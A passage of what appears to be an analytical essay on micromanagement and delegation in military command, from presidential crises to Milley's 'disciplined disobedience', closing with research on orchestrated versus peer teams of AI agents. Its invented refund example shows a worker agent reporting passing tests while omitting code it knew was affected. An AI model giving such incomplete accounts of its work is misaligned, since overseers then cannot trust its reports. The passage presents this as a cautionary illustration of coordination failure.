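| Manhunt in Iraq | Brigadier general | Predator video and radio | 4 | Unknown | Unknown | One named witness |
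| Squad positions, Ukraine | General Staff | Unknown | 6 | Perhaps distrust of reports | Unknown | One anonymous source |

The best evidence concerns presidents, because their staffs kept minutes and copies of messages. The clearest cases of micromanagement, such as the ambush and the manhunt, have no recorded result, so the table cannot show whether intervening further down the chain of command does more harm. The table also includes only cases that somebody thought worth telling, which leaves out generals who watched a screen and did not intervene.

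In three of the five presidential cases, the main motive was fear of a much larger crisis. The officers' motives are harder to establish because most of the stories come from their subordinates, who could only guess.

### Why seniors reach down

Fear of blame is the motive commanders admit to most readily. The general who watched the compound and General Clark in the Kosovo war both said they would have to answer for the result. The same fear affects armies in peacetime. According to Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash*, one soldier's drunk-driving offence can damage his commander's career, and officers who have suffered for a subordinate's mistake can become obsessively controlling. Defense One adds that computer records now expose failings nobody used to notice, even a private's wife missing a medical appointment.

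Leaders who delegate a decision may still be blamed for it. In 2017 President Trump let his defense secretary, James Mattis, set troop levels in Iraq and Syria, a power the White House usually keeps (Los Angeles Times, 2017). That spring an American air strike probably helped bring down a building in Mosul, potentially killing hundreds of civilians. Andrew Exum, who had told Singer about the brigadier in Baghdad, later served as a defense official under President Obama and thought that administration "a little too micromanaging". But after Mosul he told The Daily Signal, "You can delegate authority, but you can't delegate risk" (*In Shift From Obama, Trump Leans on Military in Fight Against Terrorism*). According to Just Security's *Delegating Commander-in-Chief Powers*, the Pentagon welcomed its new freedom at first but was soon asking whether it had a "sharp downside".

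Political stakes can make even a very small action worth a president's attention. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin, and the United States wanted to keep sending vehicles across to assert its right of entry. On 25 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) cabled the supreme allied commander in Europe, General Lauris Norstad, with instructions for what a vehicle should do at the crossing:

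- If guards made unusual demands for identification, the Americans were to ask for a Soviet officer. If none cleared the way within a reasonable time, they could drive on, as long as they did not knock anyone down.
- If they could clear an obstacle by hand, they were to do so and proceed.
- If an obstacle needed a bulldozer, a tank or explosives, they were to withdraw and ask for instructions.
- If they could not get past a crowd or a line of police without running people over or fighting, they were again to withdraw and ask.
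- If anyone fired at the vehicle, it was to withdraw.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had revised a draft of the cable, so he was helping to decide what a driver should do about a roadblock. This was micromanagement by any definition, but it was probably justified. The Chiefs explained that access to West Berlin was worth a fight, if necessary, while access to East Berlin was not. A driver at the barrier could not have worked that out for himself. The Chiefs also told Norstad the purpose of the crossings and invited him to recommend other courses of action, so he received a commander's intent along with the detailed steps.

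Political stakes are more dangerous when leaders distrust their officers. McNamara did not believe that Admiral Anderson understood what Kennedy wanted from the blockade. Johnson said that his generals knew only two words, "spend and bomb", according to Matthews, and for years he chose targets without an officer regularly present. Such distrust can grow, because officers who do not hear the political argument are less likely to act as the president wants. Kennedy tried a simpler method in 1961, when he sent troops by road to West Berlin and asked for a biography of the colonel leading them. Leaders who know the commander have less need for a report of his position every ten minutes.

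Senior officers may also interfere because they were once good at the job. Singer calls this the "Super Bowl" effect. Generals have prepared for battle all their lives, often remember their years in the field as the best of their careers, and do not want to miss the fighting because they have been promoted. This is only Singer's guess at their psychology, but it would explain why a brigadier starts placing individual soldiers, which he probably did well as a young officer. It cannot explain all micromanagement, because much of it is administrative. Defense One cites an Army study in which the rules binding a company commander filled more than 12 pages of single-spaced, nine-point type, and missing life in the field does not explain rules about training records.

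Video also gives commanders the illusion of seeing everything. Brigadier General David Coffman of the Marines, who was then working in the Pentagon's command centre, complained that in some counterterrorism operations about ten command centres watched the same target live. This "suckers us into centralized decision-making", he said in AFCEA's *Marine Corps General Decries Predator Imagery Allure*. But he also described a commander who had delegated all his authority and only had to tick off a list and call the president when the mission was over. The commander watched anyway, and his staff threw people out of the room because fifty others wanted to watch too. Coffman's explanation was "Because we can." In this case, the commander's subordinates still made the decisions.

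Juniors also send decisions upward, like the diplomats whom Sir Horace Rumbold deplored. Defense One points out that the "digital leash" works in both directions. If a lieutenant asks headquarters for guidance and the plan fails, his superior shares the blame.

Of these causes, only the illusion of seeing everything comes from the technology. Generals feared blame and presidents distrusted generals long before radio. A better link mainly lets them act on that fear and distrust while an operation is under way.

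### When central decisions pay

Some decisions ought to move upward when links improve. Suppose two companies of a battalion come under attack at the same time, and the battalion has one platoon in reserve. Each captain knows his own fight better than the battalion commander, but neither can tell whether the other needs the platoon more. The commander can compare the two fights and send the platoon where it is needed more, so his decision is worth waiting for if the wait is short.

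This trade-off has a simple form. Let *C* be the gain from better coordination when a senior decides, *D* the loss from delay, and *K* the loss from the local knowledge he lacks. Deciding centrally pays when

*C* > *D* + *K*.

Nobody can measure these quantities during a battle, but a commander can often tell which is largest. *C* is large for the reserve platoon. In the squad's ambush in Vietnam, *C* was close to zero unless other troops were nearby, while a half-minute delay could lose the whole opportunity.

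A faster link reduces *D*, and video reduces *K* somewhat. More decisions then satisfy the inequality, and a sensible army would move those up. But even a link with no delay doesn't make *D* zero, because the junior still has to wait for the senior's attention.

### The queue for the commander

Suppose each unit under a commander asks him for two decisions an hour, and each decision takes him five minutes on average. He can handle twelve an hour. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. He deals with them one at a time, in the order they arrive.

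With *n* units, 2*n* requests arrive each hour. Let *W* be the average time in hours from a request to its answer, including the time he spends on it. By a standard result of queueing theory, the average number of requests with him at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, or 2*nW*. A new request has to wait for all of these and then for its own decision. Each takes 1/12 of an hour, so

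*W* = (2*nW* + 1)/12,

which gives

*W* = 1/(12 − 2*n*).

| Units | Requests per hour | Share of the commander's time | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17% | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 7.5 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 100% | No stable limit |

The commander with five units still has ten free minutes in an average hour, yet his captains wait half an hour for a five-minute decision, because requests come in bunches and he cannot work ahead during the lulls. With six units, requests take up the full hour on average. He can't make up the time lost in a lull, so the queue tends to grow for as long as the battle lasts.

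None of these times includes sending a message, so an instantaneous link would not shorten them. Better equipment can help if it lets the commander decide faster. If video cuts each decision from five minutes to four, he can handle fifteen an hour, and the wait with five units falls from 30 minutes to 12. But if the convenience of the link leads each unit to ask three questions an hour instead of two, fifteen requests arrive every hour and the queue again grows without limit. Delegation works better, because if the captains settle half of their questions themselves, a commander who still takes five minutes per decision can answer the rest in under nine minutes on average.

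Real headquarters differ from this model. A staff can answer routine questions and put urgent ones first. A commander with a long queue usually hurries, which shortens the wait but makes the decisions worse. Requests also come in bigger bunches than in the model, because an enemy attack gives several units a problem at once, so waits are longest when answers are most urgent.

Several superiors can also end up queuing to talk to the same subordinate. In the story from the Berlin crisis of 1961, the commander of the U.S. Army in Europe telephoned his subordinate, Major General Al Watson, and found four people ahead of him, beginning with Kennedy. If each conversation lasted five minutes, he would have waited twenty minutes, and Watson would have spent that time explaining Berlin to his superiors instead of commanding the troops there.

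The story is a good illustration but not very good evidence. Orwin Talbott named the frustrated caller as General Clyde Eddleman, but General Bruce Clarke held that command from 1960 to 1962, according to the Truman Library (1961). The Joint Chiefs also addressed their cable about the crossing to Clarke, as well as Norstad. Eddleman had returned to Washington as the Army's vice chief of staff. If the call took place, the caller was probably Clarke.

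Written records do not settle whether there was a queue of calls. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962* describes the documentation of telephone calls between Washington and Berlin when the border closed as "sparse". A confidential assessment in the National Archives adds that diplomatic telegrams from Berlin took four to six hours, and that Washington had no secure telephone link to Bonn or Berlin. A queue is plausible because such slow telegrams would have given everyone a reason to telephone instead.

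The cable about vehicles suggests a way to shorten such queues. The Chiefs decided in advance how to handle most of the likely situations and told the men at the crossing to ask for instructions in only two of them. Detailed rules can save a junior from calling, as long as they cover the situation he meets.

### Two costs that nobody counts

The inequality leaves out the senior's own work, which he puts off while he does a junior's. In the queue model, the commander of five units has only ten minutes an hour to plan the next day's operations, split into short gaps between calls. His superiors can see at once that he is busy, but they will not notice the missing plan until the next day.

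Junior officers also lose practice at making decisions. Over a twelve-hour day, each of the five captains hands 24 decisions to the commander. The harm appears when the radio fails or a captain is given a battalion, and by then the commander has usually moved on. A colonel in Vietnam who had a battalion for six months got the full benefit of deciding everything himself and left his successor with captains who were used to asking.

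A fairer test would require *C* to exceed all four harms: delay, missing knowledge, the work the senior neglects and the practice the juniors lose. Under that test, seniors would make fewer decisions, particularly in a long war.

### What factories did with better links

Economists have tested part of this reasoning on manufacturing companies. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) starts from a model in which a worker with a problem can either learn the answer or ask his boss. In the model, the worker handles more problems himself when learning becomes easier, but when asking becomes easier, he asks more often and his boss decides more.

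In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in the United States and seven European countries. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. Economists matched 950 of the firms with separate data on the technology they used.

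They used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software as the measure of looking things up. ERP combines a company's records of orders, stocks, production and finance so that a manager can check them at any time. They used intranets, the private data lines that connect a firm's sites, as the measure of asking. They then compared firms of similar size in the same industry and country, adjusting for education and the number of computers.

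| Technology | Whose freedom to decide | Difference from firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager | 0.19 standard deviations more |
| Intranet | Plant manager | 0.19 standard deviations less |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Production workers | About 10 percentage points more likely to set their own tasks and pace |
| Intranet | Production workers | About 4 percentage points less likely, but not statistically significant |

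A difference of 0.19 standard deviations is modest. It would move a plant manager from the middle of the ranking up to about the 58th percentile or down to the 42nd. Given the margins of error, the true figure for either technology could be close to zero or almost twice as large. The number of computers per employee had no clear effect, which fits the theory, because a computer makes both learning and asking easier.

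Firms might have bought the technology to suit the way they were already organized. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company has its headquarters, since nearby firms were more likely to buy the software. The estimated effect of ERP then rose to almost ten times its original size, which is hard to believe and comes from only 161 firms. They did a similar check on intranets using the price of data lines in each country, and concede that both methods were weaker than they would have liked. It is more persuasive that ERP went with more freedom and intranets with less, because a well-run firm that simply delegated more and bought every new technology would have shown more freedom with both.

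These results count against Defense One's view that every improvement in information technology centralizes control. Defense One cites a Harvard study which found that chief executives became more involved in daily business between 1986 and 2006, as computers spread through offices. The timing fits that view, but this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of technology that Bloom and colleagues separate.

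Plant managers with ERP had more freedom, even though ERP also informs headquarters. In a separate survey of 431 German and Polish firms, computer managers said that ERP improved information for top and middle managers about equally. Sharing information with headquarters therefore need not move decisions upward, which supports James Andreasen's account of Ukrainian drone crews who used Delta's shared map to strike without asking permission.

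These numbers may not apply to armies, though, because a plant manager deciding whether to buy a machine has days to think and is not under fire. Bloom and colleagues also did not test whether centralizing hurt the firms that did it. In their model, moving decisions up is the right choice when it becomes easier to ask superiors.

### Lamb's case for more oversight

In *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, Lamb (2020) reviewed civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little oversight had done far more harm than the excessive oversight Americans worry about. He argues that exaggerated stories of interference have made presidents reluctant to supervise the operations they start and have encouraged officers to keep presidents at a distance.

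Lamb also rejects the popular idea that civilians should set broad goals and leave the rest to the military, calling any such strict division false and damaging. James Stavridis, a former NATO supreme commander, recommended this division to the Los Angeles Times in 2017, though he also warned that Trump's delegation might produce "rogue commanders". Lamb argues that good leaders have to look into details and occasionally override people, and he gives examples of leaders who condemn micromanagement in the strongest terms but practise it when they need to.

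Lamb applies the same criticism inside the armed forces. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he writes, some brigades found tactics that clearly worked, but senior commanders seemed unwilling to make the other brigades use them because they took mission command to mean leaving brigade commanders alone. He cites the Army's own detailed study of brigades in Iraq as evidence that successful tactics did not spread as they should have.

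This is a strong example because the senior general can compare all the brigades, while each colonel sees mainly his own. If one method greatly reduces attacks in several cities, the gain from spreading it could easily outweigh the resentment of a few colonels.

The claim that the generals were too hands-off is less certain. According to Military Times' *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019), the Army's history of the war found that commanders with new solutions to local problems were often ignored, and that superiors often penalized them for departing from policy. Generals who punish departures from policy are already intervening, and their mistake was backing the wrong tactics. More intervention by the same generals might have suppressed the good methods sooner.

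A general must also let brigades use different methods so that he can compare them and learn which works. He should let commanders experiment, study the results, and then insist on a method where the evidence is good, with exceptions for brigades that can explain why their area is different.

Lamb's historical verdict depends heavily on how he classifies the cases. In Somalia in 1993, American troops on a humanitarian and peacekeeping mission were trying to catch the warlord Mohamed Aideed. Their commander, Major General Thomas Montgomery, asked for four tanks and fourteen armoured fighting vehicles, and Les Aspin, the secretary of defense, refused. In early October, 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu. Matthews counts Aspin's refusal as interference, since Aspin was no tactician and should have left a request for 18 vehicles to the officers, whereas Lamb treats Somalia as a clear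 case of too little oversight.

Both readings are partly right. Washington should have decided whether a relief mission would turn into a manhunt, and closer attention to that decision might have prevented the battle, but the amount of armour the manhunt needed was Montgomery's decision to make. Aspin could have refused the manhunt, but letting it continue while refusing the tanks made little sense. He later said that he would have decided very differently if he had known beforehand what he knew after the battle. A historian could reasonably count Somalia as an example of either reading, so any total of such cases deserves caution.

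The slow costs of over-centralization, such as a generation of captains who never learned to make decisions, are also easy to miss in a review of this kind because they don't prompt an investigation the way an unsupervised disaster does. Another limitation is that Lamb's review is about civilians, whereas many of the worst stories about micromanagement concern officers interfering with other officers.

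### Testing his rule

Lamb's rule is that a senior should override a subordinate only when his broader responsibilities let him see a danger to the whole enterprise that the subordinate cannot see. Remembering how he once did the job himself is not reason enough.

The rule works well in several cases. Kennedy knew more than any destroyer captain about the risk of nuclear war. In 1970 Nixon could postpone the raid on the Son Tay prison camp because only he knew about his secret approach to China. The battalion commander who wanted to time an ambush by radio had no recorded advantage of this kind. Ford could see that the evacuation of Saigon had to end, but he knew no better than the Marines how many more helicopters it needed.

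The Bay of Pigs invasion shows a weakness of moving decisions upward. In April 1961, Cuban exiles sponsored by the CIA were about to invade Cuba, and a force of bombers was to destroy the country's small air force. Two days before the landing, Kennedy cut the number of bombers from 16 to 6 to hide the American role. The six bombers destroyed less than half of the Cuban aircraft. Kennedy then forbade a second strike, and the surviving planes bombed the invaders. According to Matthews, military leaders believed that the cut had doomed the invasion.

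Kennedy met Lamb's condition, because he could see diplomatic risks that the planners could not. But seeing one part of a problem better does not make a superior a better judge of the rest, and Kennedy used his knowledge of those risks to change a number whose military effect he did not understand. He would have done better to tell the planners how much American involvement he could accept and ask whether the invasion could still work. If it could not, he should have cancelled it.

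The rule also relies on the senior to judge how good his own view is. In 2003, General Franks felt sure of his map when he mistook troops in heavy fighting for idle ones. The illusion of seeing everything is most dangerous when a senior sincerely believes he sees more. Asking the subordinate before overriding him would take a few minutes and catch many such mistakes.

A superior can often share what he sees and leave the decision to his subordinate, as the brigadier in Baghdad could have done. Overriding the subordinate is easier to justify when the superior's knowledge is too complicated, too urgent or too sensitive to pass down. Kennedy could not explain Soviet intentions to every ship's captain in the time available, and Nixon could not reveal his secret.

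The rule seems too strict in one respect. A colonel's experience is a poor reason to override a good captain, but it can be very useful to a lieutenant as new as Corcoran was. If the colonel gives advice before or after the fight, the lieutenant gets most of the benefit and still practices making decisions himself.

### Remedies

Matthews suggests bringing civilian leaders into the planning so that they feel less need to interfere later. In October 1990, for example, Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, thought the plan for driving Iraq out of Kuwait was too timid. He had officers in Washington work up his own plan to drop an airborne division in the far west of Iraq and then threaten Baghdad. General Schwarzkopf pointed out that nobody could supply such a force, and the idea went no further. It wasted some staff time and annoyed Schwarzkopf, but in the middle of the war it could have led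 to thousands of deaths.

But planning gives civilians more to meddle with. In late 1997, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq over its obstruction of weapons inspectors, officials reportedly told planners which windows the cruise missiles should fly through.

Another remedy is to agree beforehand how far down the chain of command Washington may call, as General Powell did before the 1991 Gulf War. Major General William Nash, who commanded American troops in Bosnia in 1995–96, told Matthews that Washington often asked for information but was "scrupulous" about not interfering. Both cases show that a president with modern communications can leave a general alone, but they are weak evidence that the agreement made the difference, since both operations went fairly well and gave Washington little reason to panic.

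Nash's experience also supports Matthews's advice not to confuse questions with control. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the defense secretary asked the military for details because the White House, the State Department, Congress and the press were asking him for them, and so more and more charts appeared in the Pentagon's briefing room. Such questions still take up a commander's time, but a staff officer can answer most of them.

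General Milley made the Army's best-known attempt to change its own habits. In May 2017 he told an audience in Washington that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do". He thought such micromanagement would lose a war against an enemy such as Russia or China, which could jam radios and bomb any headquarters that kept transmitting. Officers would then have to act without permission, which they could not suddenly learn to do after years of asking for it.

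Milley said that an officer who is ordered to destroy the enemy on Hill 101, but finds the enemy on Hill 102, should attack Hill 102 without calling back. He called this "disciplined disobedience", meaning that a subordinate may break a specific order to achieve its purpose. The same principle lets a captain use the ford when the bridge is gone, though the Army usually states it less bluntly.

His position on failure was less clear. He said that superiors should give a medal to those who succeed and fire those who fail, though he allowed more room for mistakes in training and other less important matters. Under that rule, the officer at Hill 102 may lose his job if he attacks without asking and fails. If he calls first and gets permission, his superior shares the responsibility, so a cautious officer will call. A teacher at the Army War College told Breaking Defense that the Army had not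 "come to terms" with how much failure it would accept.

Another member of the college's faculty had watched four-star generals behave in opposite ways. Some wanted the radio frequency of a platoon they could see on Predator video, while others set broad limits and let their officers decide the rest. The scholar attributed the difference mostly to personality. If that is right, choosing generals who delegate may reduce micromanagement more than another speech or manual would.

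Defense One suggested simply turning off the phones and letting junior leaders struggle. This would give them practice, and an exercise is a good place to try it because mistakes there do less harm. In a real operation, it would also cut them off from the reserve platoon, the artillery and the warning that another battalion is about to shell the riverbank.

There is little sign that Milley's campaign changed much in its first years. General Townsend was still commanding in Iraq when Milley spoke, so Townsend's admission that superiors did not practise mission command came later.

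## Teams of AI agents under central and shared control

Programmers can change a few settings to turn a team of AI agents with a boss into a team of equals, then give both teams the same task dozens of times. This is close to refighting a battle with the same soldiers under a different style of command, a test of delegation that General Milley could not run.

### How a team of agents works

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. A programmer makes an agent by connecting the model to tools that search the web, edit files or run code, and running it in a loop. The model requests a tool, receives the result and chooses its next step. A team is several agents, often copies of one model with different instructions, that share information through messages or shared files.

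Many teams have an orchestrator, the agent that divides the work, assigns it and checks the results. The other agents are workers. In the usual design, they do nothing until the orchestrator calls on them, as He, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*. A peer-to-peer team has no orchestrator. Any agent can message any other, and the agents divide the work among themselves.

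Every agent has a limited context, the text its model can take in at once. The context has to hold the agent's instructions, its messages, the files it has opened and a record of its earlier steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limit as a drawback of central control, because the manager's context must hold the state of the whole project.

Suppose an orchestrator's context holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its twenty workers produces a 10,000-token record of what it did. The full records would fill the context and leave no room for the plan. If each worker sends a 500-token summary instead, the orchestrator has plenty of room but receives only 5 percent as much text. Each worker then has to predict which details the orchestrator will need, as the captain at the mill would have had to guess what his colonel needed to know.

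Messages between agents arrive almost instantly, but the orchestrator still has to read and answer them, so it can become a bottleneck like the commander with five captains.

### One software task, organized two ways

In an invented example, an online shop wants to switch its stored prices from dollars to whole cents, so a price of $20 becomes 2,000. Every part of the program that reads a price has to change too.

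Under central control, the orchestrator searches the code, finds that the catalogue, the checkout and the invoices use prices, and assigns one of these to each of three workers. The checkout worker notices that the refund code also reads prices. Refunds are not in its assignment, so it finishes the checkout, runs the checkout tests and reports that they pass. The orchestrator receives three good reports and declares the job done, but nobody has updated the refund code, so the next customer who returns a $20 item gets $2,000.

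The orchestrator's assignment described the change to the checkout but not its purpose, so the worker had little reason to think refunds were part of its task. The worker's short report then left out the refund code it had seen. A more careful worker would have mentioned the code and asked what to do. That would have prevented the mistake but delayed the work, because the worker would have had to wait while the orchestrator dealt with the catalogue and the invoices.

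Among peers, the checkout agent can tell the others about the refund code at once. But the invoice agent may be in the middle of a step when the message arrives, and could finish its part before reading the warning. No agent is assigned to fix refunds, so each may assume that another will do it, in which case the customer still gets $2,000. Two agents could also separately add a line that divides the price by 100, which would leave the customer with a refund of 20 cents.

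A mistake by one agent can also spread. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe how an invented fact or a misdirected message can pass through many rounds until it is hard to tell where the error began. An orchestrator that checks results can stop a worker's mistake, but if the orchestrator makes the mistake, every worker gets bad instructions.

### Which tasks suit an orchestrator

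In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with several kinds of team, including one directed by an orchestrator and one made up of peers who debated until they agreed. Each arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total text budget. The table shows the average share of tasks each arrangement completed across five of the six kinds of task.

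| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The sixth kind was work at a computer's command line, such as system administration. On these tasks, an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 percent, while agents that worked separately without communicating scored 35.0 percent.

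Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read news about regulation, another can read a company's filings and a third can assess its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object in three turns. An orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and their messages used much of the budget.

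The choice between a single agent and a team affected results far more than who controlled the team. In the table, that choice changed the result by up to 29 percentage points, while orchestrated teams and teams of peers were never more than five points apart. The gap between the two kinds of team on software bugs means little, because each model attempted only 20 bugs under each arrangement.

Orchestrators did help to keep track of information. Agents under an orchestrator failed to use something already established at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 11.2 percent among peers and 15.8 to 25.2 percent for agents alone. Kim and colleagues also report from the same experiments that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under an orchestrator. Those numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, while the share of tasks that failed rose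 by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

In web research tests that mixed strong and weak models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, and this was true of all three companies' models. If this held for other tasks, it would be an argument for spending money on strong workers before a strong orchestrator.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair but put teams at a disadvantage. The average attempt used only 4,800 tokens, and an orchestrated team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent, so it had much less text for each turn. In practice, people often set up a team because they want to use more computing power or finish sooner. The models are also a year or more old. Kim and colleagues found that teams stopped being worthwhile once one agent could solve roughly 45 percent of the tasks, so stronger models have probably made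 teams less useful for these tasks, though they have also made much bigger jobs possible.

### Delegation on a scale from 0 to 1

Commanders rarely choose between total control and total freedom. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested levels of control between these extremes in a team of AI agents. Every test used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents. At 0 on their scale, a controller plans the work, picks a worker for each step and reviews the results. At 1, there is no controller, and whichever agent holds the question can answer it, split it or pass it on.

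At the settings in between, a coordinator splits the question into pieces and sends each piece at random either to the controller or to the peers. The pieces are small at settings up to 0.5 and larger above that. Within each half of the scale, a higher setting sends more pieces to the peers. For example, about half the pieces go to the peers at both 0.25 and 0.75, but the pieces are larger at 0.75.

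Peng and colleagues tried fifteen settings on five collections of reasoning questions. They ran one collection twice, with agents that had practised on different material. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Controller only (0) | Split, then nearly all to the controller (0.0001) | Peers only (1) | Best result, with its setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied puzzles | 21.7 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 (1) |
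| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.9 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 66.7 (0.6) |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 66.2 | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.6 (0.5) |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on similar questions | 70.5 | 83.9 | 64.3 | 84.8 (0.25 and 0.5001) |
| RBench-T, graduate-level problems | 55.8 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 73.0 (0.5001) |
| SMFR, further reasoning problems | 24.3 | 41.1 | 4.2 | 41.1 (0.0001) |

A setting between the extremes did best in five of the six rows. Peng and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence for mixing control with delegation, and the results at 0.0001 support their warning. At that setting the controller still handles practically every piece, yet the score on BBH rises from 21.7 to 75.0. The gain must come mostly from splitting the question and reassembling the answers, since who decides has hardly changed. The best setting sends every piece to the peers in the first MMLU-Pro row and almost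 none for SMFR.

Central control clearly beat the peers on competition mathematics and SMFR but lost badly on BBH. The agents had practised on other BBH puzzles, which may have helped the peers because they rely partly on experience to choose whom to pass a question to. The peers' score of 64.3 percent on MMLU-Pro is the average of two very different runs, which scored about 46 and 82 percent.

Small pieces of work gave more consistent results across runs than large ones, probably because they left the agents fewer choices. Detailed command has the same appeal for an officer who needs a company in exactly the right place when the artillery opens fire.

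### Supervising only what you delegate

In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) removed the orchestrator and gave its duties to the agents. When one agent hands a job to another, the software records a commitment. The agent that accepts the job must do it and report any problems. The agent that delegated it must follow its progress, check the result and find a replacement if the job goes wrong. The agent that accepted the job can delegate part of it on the same terms. No agent sees the whole plan, and each supervises only the jobs it has handed out, like an officer who supervises his immediate subordinates but not theirs.

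The most relevant test was Claw-Eval, a set of jobs that involve several online services, some of which the testers make fail on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish a job alone. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, their mechanism scored 63.0, against 44.3 for the best of ten rivals, an orchestrated system called AgentVerse. With the much stronger GPT-5.4, the scores were 72.8 and 66.5. AgentNet, the peer-to-peer system that Peng and colleagues used, scored 36.4 with Qwen3-4B and 49.1 with GPT-5.4. On jobs that one agent could do alone, the mechanism still helped the small model with competition mathematics, scoring 50.0 against 36.7 for the best rival. With GPT-5.4 it made little difference, tying with the best rivals in mathematics and scoring 97.0 on short programming exercises, against 98.5 for the best rival.

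The mechanism's advantage was in repairing failures rather than noticing them. With GPT-5.4, AgentVerse's agents changed course after 96 percent of tool failures, but only 41 percent of those changes solved the problem. Under the mechanism, agents changed course after 99 percent of failures, and 67 percent of those changes solved the problem.

When the experimenters removed the delegator's duty to supervise, the score fell from 72.8 to 60.4, below AgentVerse's. It fell almost as far, to 61.5, when they gave the original task only to the most suitable agent instead of to all of them. So the mechanism's success also depended on every agent knowing the task from the start. Chinese commanders in Korea similarly briefed their junior leaders on the whole plan.

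Nguyen and colleagues also spread a fixed set of tools across increasing numbers of agents, up to sixteen. Their mechanism kept the highest score and slowed down less than the alternatives. Sixteen agents is still a small team, about the size of an understrength platoon.

### Who answers for the whole

An orchestrated team can finish every assignment and still produce something dangerous. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Of the 100 test records, 28 showed sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 each, that would cost $108,000, which is more than the $100,000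 allowed. The program could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice each one.

The team had a manager, which divided the program into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. The experimenters compared it with a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tried, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and five or less for two weaker models. But greater ability did not always widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's team lost only 3 points, while the other models' teams lost 12 to 17.

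As in the refund example, the teams' main weakness was that each coder took care of its own part, and the team was less likely than an agent working alone to run the finished program on patient records. Even when an agent on a team noticed missed cases, it was less likely to try to fix them. Testing, noticing and attempting a repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the safety gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in news recommendations much less well.

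Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat and having the agents review each other's work. Giving the manager more to decide, either by having it review every part or by requiring the coders to bring safety concerns to it, did not reliably help either. Requiring coders to report concerns is of little use if nobody runs the test that would reveal them.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a specification of what a safe system must do and shared it with everyone. It also made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Across the models, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Naming a safety lead without the specification raised it by about 26 points, and the specification alone by about 15, though less consistently. The same combination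 worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

The safety lead was one of the coders, not the manager. Somebody had to be responsible for the whole, but the manager did not have to make the decisions. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude, so the result may not hold for other companies' models.

### When each agent has its own user

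Unlike the sepsis team, which shared a task, some agents each work for a different person but draw on the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests. This coordinator has no subordinates to micromanage. Its advantage is that it has all the requests in one context and can weigh them against each other, like the battalion commander deciding which company needs the reserve platoon.

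In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could talk to each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Many agents never acted, and as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

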